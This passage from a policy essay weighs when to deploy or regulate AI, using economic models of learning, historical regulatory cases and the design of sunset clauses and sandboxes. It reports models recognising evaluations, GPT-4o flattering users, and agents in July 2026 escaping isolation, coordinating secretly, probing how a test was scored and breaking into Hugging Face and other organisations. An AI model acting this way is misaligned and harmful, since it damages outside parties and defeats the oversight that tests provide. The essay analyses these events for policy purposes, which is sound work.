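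Suppose that the planner can withdraw AI after the first period. With a probability μ of harm, and β for the weight on the later period, using AI everywhere at once is worthwhile when

$$(b-\mu d)+\beta(1-\mu)\,b>0$$

The first term is the expected result now. The second is the later benefit, which comes only if AI proves harmless, because the planner withdraws AI if it proves harmful. The sum can be positive even if the first term is negative, so it can make sense to accept an expected loss now to learn whether AI is harmless.

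An invented example shows how much the value of early use depends on whether AI can be withdrawn. Let *b* be 10, *d* be 30 and the chance of harm 35%, and weigh both periods equally. Using AI for one period has an expected value of −0.5, so a planner who could learn nothing would never use it. If withdrawal is free, full use in the first period is worth −0.5 + 0.65 × 10 = 6. If withdrawal is impossible, the best plan is to start with about 46% of the economy, which is worth 1.

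Suppose the planner can wait a period while a lab looks for harm, then use AI only if the lab finds none. If the lab would catch a real harm with probability *p*, waiting is worth 7*p* − 0.5. When withdrawal is free, waiting is therefore better than deploying immediately only if the lab would catch harm more than 93% of the time, but 22% is enough when withdrawal is impossible.

Gans compares each case with a planner who expects to learn nothing. Here, an optimist would use AI based on present evidence, and a pessimist would not.

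| How the planner learns | Effect on early adoption if it is reversible | Effect if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| In a lab | None | Slower for an optimist, none for a pessimist |

Gans differs from Acemoglu and Lensman in his assumption about whether learning depends on use. They agree that an optimist should be more careful if adoption is irreversible. Both leave out the possibility that use makes a disaster more likely, which was very important in the climate models. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest it as a subject for later work, and including it would weaken the case for learning by doing.

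Gans thinks lab results carry over well when the thing under study behaves the same way outside, as with drugs or building materials, but badly when people change their behaviour in response. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once everyone has it. Chatbots might demotivate students at first by making assessment harder and later give them good personal tuition, so a lab that saw only the early effect would hold back something useful.

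He extends the argument to the choice of policy in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), where two technologies compete and regulators learn about each one's harm only after firms have used it. Making firms pay for harm afterwards works at least as well as taxing a technology known to be harmful. The tax does at least as well as a ban on using the technology, and a ban on researching it does worst. Bans do badly because they remove any reason to improve a harmful technology, whose benefits might otherwise come to exceed its harm.

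The ranking applies to moderate harms. Gans accepts that the case for a ban grows stronger if the harm would outweigh the benefits of even an improved version of the technology, and that caution is again warranted if research alone can reveal the harm. He also assumes that firms can't pay more than the technology earns. Liability would therefore do little to deter a developer whose system might cause a catastrophe, since the damage would far exceed what the developer could pay.

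### Testing on a few people

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites the view of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the only way to deal properly with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn." The paper's model also allows release to a limited group. The chance of learning something useful from *n* users is (*n*/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees an answer and α is below 1. If κ is a million, a trial with 10,000 people has a 10% chance of giving an answer when α is 0.5 and a 63% chance when α is 0.1. When α is close to zero, even a tiny trial is almost certain to give an answer, much like learning in a lab. When κ is the whole population, only full release is sure to give an answer.

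Without regulation, a developer would test too little and release too much, because it bears little of the harm and may underestimate it. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore want the regulator to decide whether a system needs a trial, and then use the results to decide on wider release. Their argument assumes that the developer can still withdraw the system.

They report that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that firms would hold back a product to learn about its risks. In April 2026 Anthropic did so with Claude Mythos, through a restricted release called Project Glasswing. The model's ability to find software flaws therefore became known before general release.

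### What tests have caught and missed

Tests of ability are falling behind the systems they measure. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at 60 minutes. By May it could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, because it considers longer estimates unreliable with its current tasks. New tasks would fix this, but they take time to write, and meanwhile the lab becomes less likely to catch a danger that may be growing.

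Models can also often tell a test from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models records of tests and of real use and asked them which were tests. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, against 92% for the human comparison group. Good behaviour in an obvious test is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the study doesn't prove that models behave better when they notice a test.

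Some faults have come to light only in use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), admits that the results of its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. This matches Gans's reversible case almost exactly, because use revealed the harm and OpenAI could undo the change on a model it hosted.

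The incidents of July 2026 are harder to count as evidence for either waiting or deploying. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. According to the Anadolu Agency, a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

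Acemoglu and Lensman could point out that people learned all this from tests, without any sector adopting the agents. Gans could answer that the tests revealed so much because the agents reached real systems by accident. Both would be right, but the incidents also show that learning in the lab can harm outsiders, which neither model includes. A ban on release would not have prevented the attacks. Stricter isolation might have, but it would have to hold agents that were trying to get out and still be realistic enough to show what they would do outside.

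Delays in disclosure are another reason not to treat a quiet period as good news. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Outsiders heard nothing of the Anthropic breaches for up to three months, and anyone following Acemoglu and Lensman's formula would have grown steadily more confident in that time. Firms may also go quiet on purpose. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a firm that controls how often the public sees signals about its system's performance and safety, and finds that the firm can benefit from withholding them just before a major change. A year without reported incidents is good evidence of safety only if someone independent was looking for problems and was free to report them.

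### Data that would settle the dispute

The most useful figure would be the share of real harms that developers catch before release. Estimating it would require a record of every serious fault in each model, including those that companies found and fixed privately, with the date and stage at which each was found. If tests caught 75% of these faults, the invented example above would favour deploying immediately if the model could be withdrawn without loss, and waiting if it could not be withdrawn at all. The record would therefore also need to include how long each withdrawal took and how much of the harm remained.

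Companies that release a model in stages could also report how many people were using it when each fault appeared. That would give estimates of κ and α for different kinds of harm. Fraud might show up among a few thousand users, while an effect on schools or elections might appear only after millions of people had used the model for several years. Regulators could then ask for small trials to find the harms that such trials can reveal, and use other precautions for the rest.

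Researchers could find out how much models change their behaviour when they notice a test by comparing the models' behaviour on the same tasks in an obvious test and, with users' permission, in ordinary use. If the results matched, lab evidence would deserve more trust than it gets now.

None of these records would provide much evidence about a catastrophe. The best available evidence is smaller failures of the same kind, such as agents escaping from a test. Independent investigators would have to study each failure and work out what stopped it from becoming worse, because a failure is reassuring if safeguards contained it, but not if the agents lacked the skill to go further.

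## Whether regulation has stalled technologies for good

Opponents of early AI rules argue mostly from pending bills, which can't show how long a mistaken rule lasts. Older technologies have longer records of regulation. Critics commonly blame regulation for halting nuclear power in the United States, supersonic airliners, and genetically modified crops in Europe. Judging that claim requires knowing what each rule did, what else held the technology back, how long the effect lasted, and what it took to undo.

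### Nuclear power in the United States

Federal regulators never banned nuclear power, but they repeatedly changed what a company had to build and how it had to document the work, often after construction had begun. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (2026), Roger Pielke of the American Enterprise Institute reports that a plant cost about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s, in 2010 dollars. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the most expensive plants cost nearly $11,000. But 38 of the 51 reactors completed after the accident averaged between $3,000 and $6,000, and ten cost more, according to Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*. Utilities cancelled orders for 120 reactors between 1972 and 1982, and nobody started building a new one between 1978 and 2013.

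Ted Nordhaus, who runs the pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute, blames regulation for most of this. In the institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, he points out that costs jumped twice, each time just after regulators rewrote their requirements. The 1971 Calvert Cliffs court ruling forced the regulator to consider environmental effects in much more detail. Reactors completed under the new rules cost about 25% more and took over two years longer. Regulators added hundreds more requirements after the Three Mile Island accident, and the median cost of reactors then under construction was 2.8 times that of earlier ones. Companies sometimes had to tear out and redo finished work.

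But costs were rising before either event. A March 1968 government report, described in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, put the increase over the previous year at 15–20%. Some of the causes, such as more expensive labour and materials, also affected coal and oil plants. In the 1970s inflation was high and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, so some orders would have been lost whatever the regulations.

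Comparing countries helps separate these causes. Nordhaus, Jessica Lovering and Arthur Yip (2016) collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built in the world, and concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. According to the Breakthrough Institute's summary, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, the United States was an outlier, and costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in South Korea.

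Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, argued that the original paper used data selectively and relied on "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. If a company borrows at 8% and spends evenly, interest adds about 22% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build and about 88% to one that takes fifteen. Overnight costs therefore understate how much the price of American plants rose, including the part of the increase that came from regulatory delay.

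Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* that indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the cost increase for one standard reactor design between 1976 and 1987. Regulation caused some of this increase, because engineers had to redesign plants to meet new requirements, but indirect costs also include ordinary management.

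They then modelled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in. The cost of building it more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30% of the increase came from safety staff and procedures interfering with work on site. The rest came mainly from design changes and from falling productivity that no rule directly required. In one survey, workers blamed missing materials and tools for 27% of their unproductive time.

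That 30% leaves out any influence that safety rules had on the new design or on workers' morale, and the containment's direct cost was only 3–4% of a whole plant's cost. The Cato Institute, a think tank usually hostile to regulation, says the effect of rules is hard to separate from that of management and design, and notes that some rules followed real accidents, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Regulation clearly raised costs, most of all for plants that were half-built in 1979, but no study gives a reliable figure for its share of the increase.

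Newer work puts more weight on how countries organised their industries. Pielke notes that South Korea built one design repeatedly, and its cost per kilowatt fell by about 40% from the first reactor to the latest. He also cites a 2025 study by Liu, He, Qiu and Kammen, which found that Chinese costs fell from about $5,180 to $1,300 as domestic parts replaced imports. A Finnish thesis by Heikkilä (2025), *Regulaatioerojen vaikutukset ydinvoimaloiden rakennuskustannuksiin ja -aikatauluihin*, found that differences in regulation matter and that building several similar units lowers costs. The Asian figures need some caution, because Eash-Gates and colleagues found little independently verified cost data from China, Japan or South Korea.

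### What the long gap did to builders

Existing plants kept running. According to Pielke, American nuclear output more than doubled between the accident and 1990 as unfinished plants came into service, and it is still well above China's. But no new construction began for 35 years.

The cost of that gap became clear at Vogtle in Georgia, where two reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and more than $16 billion over the estimate, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025). Pielke cites an Energy Department report that attributes the problems to poor early engineering, late deliveries, parts that failed their tests, and workers who had no experience building reactors after 30 years without any to build. The second reactor cost less than the first, so the skills can return, but the early mistakes are expensive. The owners of a similar project in South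 Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

Changing the licensing rules has been easier. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already created a simpler route in 1989 that let a company get one licence to build and operate a plant, but construction did not resume for another 24 years. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced licensing fees, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules within 18 months.

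The NRC then moved quickly. In March 2026 it approved Part 53, a voluntary licensing route that lets applicants rely more on calculated risk and less on prescriptive requirements (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Since May, developers have been able to reuse general findings on many environmental questions (National Law Review, *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects*, 2026). In July the NRC proposed 17 more changes in a single 553-page rule, which its chairman expects to finish around the turn of the year (POWER, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In October it set deadlines of 6 to 18 months for contested hearings, which often used to take years (The Vanguard USA, *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings*, 2026). The 2025 order also called for clearer limits on design changes during construction.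 Pielke, in the second part of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, considers such changes the costliest regulatory tool of the period after Three Mile Island.

Faster licences don't supply welders or factories that can forge reactor vessels. The Energy Department estimates that suppliers won't invest without a firm order for at least five to ten identical reactors. The NRC may also struggle to use its new rules well. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell says the people the agency has lost are "the very senior, most experienced folks."

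### Supersonic airliners

Since 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has forbidden civil aircraft to fly faster than sound over American land without special permission, because sonic booms disturb people on the ground. The agency acted after opinion surveys showed concern about the noise, according to *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026).

But supersonic airliners were already in trouble. Congress had stopped paying for an American one in 1971, and in early 1973, before the ban took effect, Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy the Anglo-French Concorde. Oil prices rose sharply that autumn. Concorde carried only about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. The British and French governments paid for its development, and only their national airlines bought it. The American ban didn't cover flights over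 the Atlantic, and Concorde flew that route from the 1970s until 2003. If the route had been very profitable, some manufacturer would probably have built a successor.

The ban still did some damage by closing routes such as New York to Los Angeles, which might have supported a larger fleet and spread development costs over more aircraft. It also limited speed rather than noise, so a manufacturer gained nothing by making a quieter supersonic aircraft. This is Gans's objection to bans. The FAA had acknowledged in 1973 that the rule could change as the technology improved, but nobody had much reason to improve it.

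In June 2025 Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flights over land by 3 December. The agency missed that date, according to the National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), and proposed a replacement on 30 June 2026. The new rule would allow these flights if the boom's pressure at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. Pilots can achieve this by choosing a speed and altitude at which the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic, an American company, did so with a test aircraft in February 2025, according to Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026).

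The House passed a bill to the same effect in March 2026, and it is now before the Senate. The FAA still has to write noise standards for take-off and landing, and it hopes to finish everything by mid-2027. A manufacturer would then still have to design, certify and sell an airliner. The ban never applied over the sea, which makes up almost all of the route from New York to London, although news coverage of the proposal mentions three-hour flights between the two cities.

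### Genetically modified crops in Europe

From October 1998 until 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops. It had not banned them, but several governments blocked every application until stricter rules were in place. The 2001 directive on the release of GM organisms was meant to break the deadlock. It required an environmental risk assessment for each plant, made companies monitor approved crops and limited approvals to ten years.

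Approvals resumed in 2004, but mostly for imported food and animal feed. Farmers in the EU grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, and they grow most of it in Spain. Consumers distrusted GM food, and supermarkets took it off their shelves. National politicians had little reason to defend it, and since 2015 governments have been able to ban GM crops on their own territory even if the EU approves them. The directive made approval slow and expensive, but because so few shops wanted to sell GM food, it is hard to say how many more crops a lighter rule would have produced.

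In 2018 the EU's highest court held that these rules also covered plants made with gene editing, a newer technology, even if the changes were small ones that conventional breeding could have produced. Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026) reports that the European Parliament voted 431 to 201 in June 2026 to exempt many of these plants. The vote followed more than eight years of negotiation, according to the industry-backed ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026).

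The new law leaves most of the old system in place. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, plants with a limited number of changes that breeders could have made conventionally will count as ordinary plants. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Any plant that tolerates herbicides or makes its own insecticide will need them too, and those are the two traits that made GM crops a commercial success in the Americas. The law will apply two years after it enters into force. Organic farmers' groups still oppose it, partly because they fear patents will give a few companies control over seeds.

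European farmers may nevertheless benefit fairly quickly, because companies abroad kept developing new crops and the knowledge was not lost. Low-gluten wheat, drought-tolerant maize and disease-resistant potatoes are already on sale or close to it outside the EU. Europe may have lost part of its own industry, though. The German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to the United States in 2012.

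### A ban that left little trace

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Most complied. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety precautions the following February, and the US government issued guidelines with similar precautions in 1976.

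Worried about work at Harvard, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, then imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments. A panel of residents with no stake in the research heard evidence for several months and recommended letting the work continue with some extra safeguards. The council adopted that advice in February 1977, seven months after it first acted. The biotechnology company Biogen later set up laboratories in the city, which became one of the world's main centres of the industry.

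The new technology barely slowed down. Genentech, founded in California in 1976, made human insulin in bacteria two years later, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. The restrictions were short and covered only some experiments, and the universities kept their staff and laboratories throughout. There was also existing demand, since diabetics already used insulin, whereas few airlines wanted Concorde.

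### Repealing a rule and recovering an industry

| Case | What it took to change the rule | What remained to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| American nuclear construction | A simpler licence in 1989, then an act of Congress, a presidential order and new rules in 2024–26 | Component factories, experienced crews and buyers willing to pay for the first plants |
| Supersonic flight over land | 53 years until the FAA proposed a replacement, which it has yet to finish | An airliner that meets the noise rules, and airlines to buy it |
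| Gene-edited crops in the EU | More than eight years of negotiation, with the law due to apply from about 2028 | European breeding companies and the trust of shoppers, though seeds can come from abroad |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | Seven months and a citizens' panel | Almost nothing |

In the earlier example of a rule that might prove mistaken, the legislature's decision depended on the one-time loss from repealing it. For nuclear power, most of that loss was the industry's decline, which continued as long as nobody was building. Suppose 5% of a technology's experienced people retire or change jobs each year and nobody replaces them. After seven months 97% are left, after ten years 60%, and after thirty years 21%. A rule that stops work for a few months is therefore much easier to reverse than one that stops it for a generation, even if the legal text is identical.

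The decline also depends on whether people elsewhere continue the work. A country that stops building reactors can later hire Korean engineers, and European farmers can buy American seed. If the whole world observed a restriction for decades, nobody could turn to foreign suppliers or experts. That would be closer to Fisher and Krutilla's loss of the last breeding pair. In both respects, a brief national pause in AI would resemble the one in Cambridge, while a long international ban would be more like the American nuclear gap, but with no foreign builders to learn from.

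### How far these cases generalise

All three main cases are included because the technology stalled, so they can't show how often regulation has that effect. Larger collections exist, but they serve a different purpose. AI Impacts, a research group, wants to know when concerns about harm to others can outweigh large incentives. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it looks for cases in which somebody could have expected substantial value from a technology but didn't pursue it because of such concerns.

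In a related essay, *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies, even though many at the time thought their development was inevitable. His longlist had about 160 candidate cases when he described it online, and he warned that many still needed much more analysis. Both projects set out to learn whether restraint is possible, but critics of regulation could use the same lists to argue that restraint becomes permanent.

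Neither use is safe without knowing why each technology stopped. Fashion may have helped petrol cars displace early electric ones, but batteries were also poor until recently. Many abandoned technologies would have failed under any rules, and supersonic airliners may be among them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value that large countries have forgone by not pursuing geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, at between one and ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. That figure is a forecast of benefits from something nobody has tried at scale, so it is little guide to how quickly the technology could develop if governments changed their minds.

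Lists of this kind also miss recoveries. Suppose governments restricted 100 technologies, of which 20 never came back and 80 recovered within ten years. A researcher who looks for technologies that are missing today will find the 20 and few of the 80, and may conclude that restrictions are nearly always permanent. Few people remember the Cambridge moratorium, because biotechnology did so well afterwards. Lists can also undercount permanent losses, because a rule might stop anyone from inventing a technology, and no list will include it.

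### Evidence that would settle it

A fair test would list every ban, moratorium and major tightening that a few governments imposed between, say, 1960 and 2000, regardless of what happened next. It would record when each restriction ended and how long the technology then took to catch up with its progress in countries that never had one. To separate the effect of rules from that of weak demand, it would also need the number of firm orders just before each restriction began, which in Concorde's case was already falling.

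The current reforms will provide some evidence too. If licensing was the main obstacle to American nuclear power, companies should order reactors soon after the new rules take effect, and even the first ones should cost much less than Vogtle. If the main obstacle is lost skill, the first reactors will still be expensive, but the fifth or tenth will be noticeably cheaper. If companies order few reactors despite easier licences, the obstacle is probably demand or finance. Airlines' orders after the FAA finishes its rules will allow a similar test for supersonic aircraft.

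Europe will have the clearest record, because its new law requires a public database of the plant varieties it treats as conventional. Within a few years of 2028, anyone will be able to count these varieties and look up their breeders to see how many come from European companies and how many from companies that developed their seeds elsewhere while the old rules were in force.

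## How easily AI rules are undone, and what temporary rules add

The rules on nuclear power and GM crops had decades to shape their industries. AI rules are at most about three years old, and governments have already revoked, rewritten or postponed several of the best known. This record only partly counters Thierer and Rinehart's fear that early AI rules will stick, because hardly any of these rules had begun to apply when governments changed them.

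### Three rules that did not last as written

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, which needed no vote in Congress. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on the day he took office. By then, federal agencies had carried out about a hundred tasks under the order, but the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule for developers never became final. The department's AI testing centre survived under a new name, CAISI, and the Trump administration kept the chief AI officers whom agencies had appointed.

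This may reassure opponents of regulation, but it is less reassuring to anyone who wants restraint, because developers and foreign governments can't rely on a precaution that the next president can cancel with a signature.

Colorado's AI Act took longer to undo. Governor Polis signed it in May 2024, and it was due to start in February 2026. Legislators then postponed it to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal judge blocked enforcement on 27 April while the litigation continued. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before any court had decided whether the act was lawful. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out that the original act therefore never took effect.

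The replacement is narrower. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, and it requires companies to document those tools and inform the people affected. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), but adds a provision that voids contract clauses by which a company passes on liability for its own discrimination (Holland & Knight, 2026). The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless the xAI case delays it too.

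The EU's AI Act of 2024 was due to impose its main duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, on 2 August 2026. The technical standards that firms needed to comply were not ready, and the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The same law also tightened the act by banning AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

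| Rule | What had applied before the change | What it took to change it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Agencies' own tasks, but no final reporting rule | One signature | The testing centre and agency AI officers |
| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Nothing | Three legislative sessions, under pressure from lawsuits | A narrower law, from 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties, 2024 | Nothing | About eight months from proposal to law | The duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 |

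The rules in Colorado and Europe had too little time to become entrenched, and few firms, auditors or officials had come to depend on them. Both cases show that legislators will retreat from a rule before it takes effect, when retreating is easiest.

These cases also show little about whether governments correct mistakes. Neither the Colorado act nor the European high-risk duties had taken effect, so nobody could have learned from experience that they were wrong. Colorado's legislators acted after what Holland & Knight call months of legal and political pressure. The privacy group EPIC complained that they had removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If the legislature would have repealed a good act under the same pressure, the repeal isn't an example of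 useful reversibility, in which a government keeps the rules that work.

Late changes also discourage firms from preparing early. Companies that prepared for Colorado's June date spent money on a duty that no longer exists, while those that did nothing avoided the expense. Firms that notice this will prepare late for the next deadline, then ask for another delay because they aren't ready.

Better evidence will come from rules that have applied for some time. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and companies have published safety frameworks to comply with it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom warned in May 2026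 that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets" for Congress to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Each law may be easy enough to amend, but replacing all of them at once means overcoming opposition from legislators and attorneys general in fifty states.

### Laws with an end date

An ordinary law stays in force until its opponents find the votes to repeal it. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the law's supporters have to find the votes instead. This matters only because legislators often fail to act promptly on what they learn.

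Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) treats temporary laws as decisions made in stages. The legislature acts on early evidence, watches what happens and decides again with more information. Gersen thought this well suited to newly recognised risks, where a permanent law may rest on a mistaken first impression. Sofia Ranchordás, in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), also saw temporary laws as a way to learn, provided somebody evaluates them before they expire. She warned that politicians often include an end date only to win over reluctant colleagues.

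The earlier example of a rule that might be mistaken shows what the clause gains and loses. With even odds, the rule brings 30 a period if the harm is real and loses 20 a period if it isn't. Let *s* be the chance that a mistaken permanent rule survives into the second period. Under a sunset clause, let *a* be the chance that the legislature renews a good rule and *r* the chance that it renews a mistaken one. The clause is worth having when

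$$20\,(s-r)\;>\;30\,(1-a)$$

The left side is the benefit of ending mistaken rules that would otherwise have survived, and the right side is the loss from good rules that lapse. Suppose a mistaken permanent rule would survive 70% of the time and the legislature would renew a good rule 90% of the time. The sunset clause is then better if the legislature renews fewer than 55% of mistaken rules. If it renews nearly everything, the clause adds only the risk that a good rule will lapse by accident.

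Nobody seems to have counted how many temporary laws lapse across all subjects, but parts of the record are well known. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general sunset law, which scheduled state agencies for abolition unless legislators renewed them. By 1981, 36 states had one. About a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs, partly because the reviews took a lot of time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system and, in several hundred reviews, has abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and merged or reformed many others.

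American surveillance law shows how renewal can become routine. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 2001, set 16 of its powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept end dates on the other two, wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and orders for business records, and on a third power added in 2004. Congress renewed these three several more times before they lapsed in March 2020, when the House, the Senate and the president couldn't agree. Another surveillance power, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, was due to expire in 2012, but Congress renewed it that year and again in 2018 and 2024.

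Legislators may have renewed the laws because they judged them useful, so a high renewal rate doesn't prove that the laws were bad. What Congress and the public knew at each vote is more telling. From 2006 the government used the power over business records to collect the phone records of most Americans in bulk, under an interpretation it kept secret. Congress therefore renewed the law in 2010 and 2011 without public debate on its most important use. Edward Snowden disclosed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended bulk collection when the law next came up for renewal in 2015. The end date gave reformers leverage only once the information was public. An AI rule with an end date would need the reports and independent tests that Winter and Bullock want, so that legislators could make an informed decision about renewing it.

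Useful laws can lapse too. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, used mainly by private companies, protects them from antitrust liability when they share information about threats. Congress let it expire in September 2025, then revived it briefly. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), objections to the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency helped hold up a longer renewal.

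AI law has at least one complete example of a sunset clause at work. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 required certain businesses to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI, and it was due to repeal itself in May 2025. Legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the duty to disclose. Sunset clauses are supposed to prompt this kind of revision, although a single year can't have produced much evidence about how the law worked.

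### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox makes a temporary exception to a rule instead of making the rule itself temporary. A few firms test a product for a limited time under relaxed or adapted rules while a regulator watches. In Guerreiro and colleagues' terms, the regulator learns about the product by exposing a small number of users to it.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, alone or with other countries. A firm and the authority running the sandbox agree on a plan for developing or testing an AI system, normally before the firm sells it. The authority gives advice and can stop the test if it finds a serious risk that the firm can't reduce. If the firm follows the plan and the advice in good faith, the authority can't fine it for breaching the act, but the firm must still pay for any damage it causes to others. At the end, the authority writes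 a report that the firm can use as evidence that it complies. The act also allows some tests in real conditions outside a sandbox for up to six months, which can be extended once by another six.

The sandboxes were originally due by 2 August 2026, the day the main high-risk duties were to begin, so some firms would have had no time to use one first. The amending law moved the sandbox deadline to August 2027, which leaves at most a few months for testing before the duties start that December. Spain started early and chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025.

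The best evidence on sandboxes comes from British finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened one in 2016, and its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first year. The FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test. About 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and at least 40% had received investment during or after the test. These figures can't show that the sandbox helped, because the FCA picked firms it considered promising.

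Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues (2024) dealt with part of that problem in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare firms already admitted with similar firms admitted later. Firms raised about 15% more capital after entering, and their chance of raising any rose by about 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. Investors seem to have treated admission as a sign that the regulator had examined the firm and found nothing alarming.

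This is good evidence that a sandbox helps start-ups find money, but weak evidence on whether customers were safer or whether the FCA wrote better rules afterwards, which is what matters for the option to regulate later. Ranchordás (2021) criticised sandboxes on similar grounds in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*. Regulators choose the participants, rarely have a proper comparison group and often publish little, so they can't easily tell whether a result would hold for the whole market.

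Sandboxes suit some AI systems better than others. A tool that ranks job applicants can run in three companies for six months, and an inspector can compare its choices with those of human recruiters. A trial of that size would miss slower effects, such as AI's effects on schools, and would not protect against systems that escape the trial, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

An exemption from a rule can also last as long as a law. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act of 2025 would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules, renewable for up to ten years in total. By then a firm would have built its business on the exemption, so ending it would be much like imposing a new rule.

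### Temporary bans on state law

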